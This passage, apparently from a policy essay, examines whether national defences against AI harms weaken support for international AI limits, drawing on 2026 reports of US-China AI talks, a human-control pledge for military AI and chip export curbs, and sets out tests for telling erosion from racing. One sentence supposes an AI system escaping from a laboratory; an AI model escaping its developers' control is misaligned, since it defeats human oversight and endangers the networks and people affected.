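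Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the plans in a speech that month. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

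An incident channel is a shared defence because, if an AI system escapes from a laboratory in one country, a quick warning gives the other country time to disconnect vulnerable networks. Shared testing methods can also help both countries. Like other shared defences, these measures would weaken the case for a limit only by making both countries safer.

Trump and Xi went a little further when they met on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent as saying that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. This restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves them free to develop it. Before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that Russia was talking with China and the US about a joint commitment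 to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such a restriction can slow China's progress, but unlike the limits in the climate models, it involves no restraint by the United States in return. A government trying to stay ahead would favour it regardless of how well protected its own country was.

### How to tell erosion from other explanations

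The missile record is essentially one treaty between two countries, and the AI agreements were only months old at the end of 2026. Under one president, the American government was also building missile defences, avoiding AI regulation and trying to lead the world in AI. As with comparisons of countries' climate policies, a correlation between defences and opposition to limits would be weak evidence about which caused the other. However, the possible causes would produce different patterns.

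| | Erosion | A threat to the rival | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resists a limit | The protected country | Its rival | Any country that values a lead, protected or not |
| When resistance grows | When the country expects to be safer | When the rival expects to lose its deterrent | When a lead seems more valuable or closer |
| Which limits it affects | Those aimed at harms the defence reduces | Those on weapons the defence could stop | Any that would slow the country down |

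The last row may offer the most practical test. Suppose a government finishes a large programme to protect its power grid and hospitals from cyberattack. If it then loses interest in limits aimed at cyberattack but still supports those aimed at biological weapons, erosion is a plausible explanation. If it opposes both kinds of limit even though it is no better protected against a pandemic than before, racing or a general dislike of regulation is a more likely explanation.

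A government that rejected limits before it had any serious defences, or expected to have them, cannot have done so because defences made it feel safe. As with flood defences, stronger evidence would come from comparing governments that finished a planned defence on time with similar ones that finished late. Internal papers in which officials argued that a limit was no longer worth the burden because the country could cope without it would also be evidence of erosion.

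If the best-protected countries were among the first to propose limits, or if officials said that stronger defences let them accept some risk of cheating, that would count against erosion. Defences would then be making an agreement easier, as they can in models of AI races.

Opinion polls could help answer the part of the question about voters if pollsters told a random half of respondents about a new defence programme before asking everyone about limits.

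AI defences that threaten a rival would be harder for it to detect than missile defences. Satellites can photograph an interceptor site, but nobody can count the weaknesses that another country has repaired in its software. A government that relied on being able to sabotage its rival's data centres might lose that ability without knowing it. It might also wrongly fear that it had lost the ability, and build new means of attack in response. A sign of this would be that the government objected to its rival's defences but said little about the rival's AI models.
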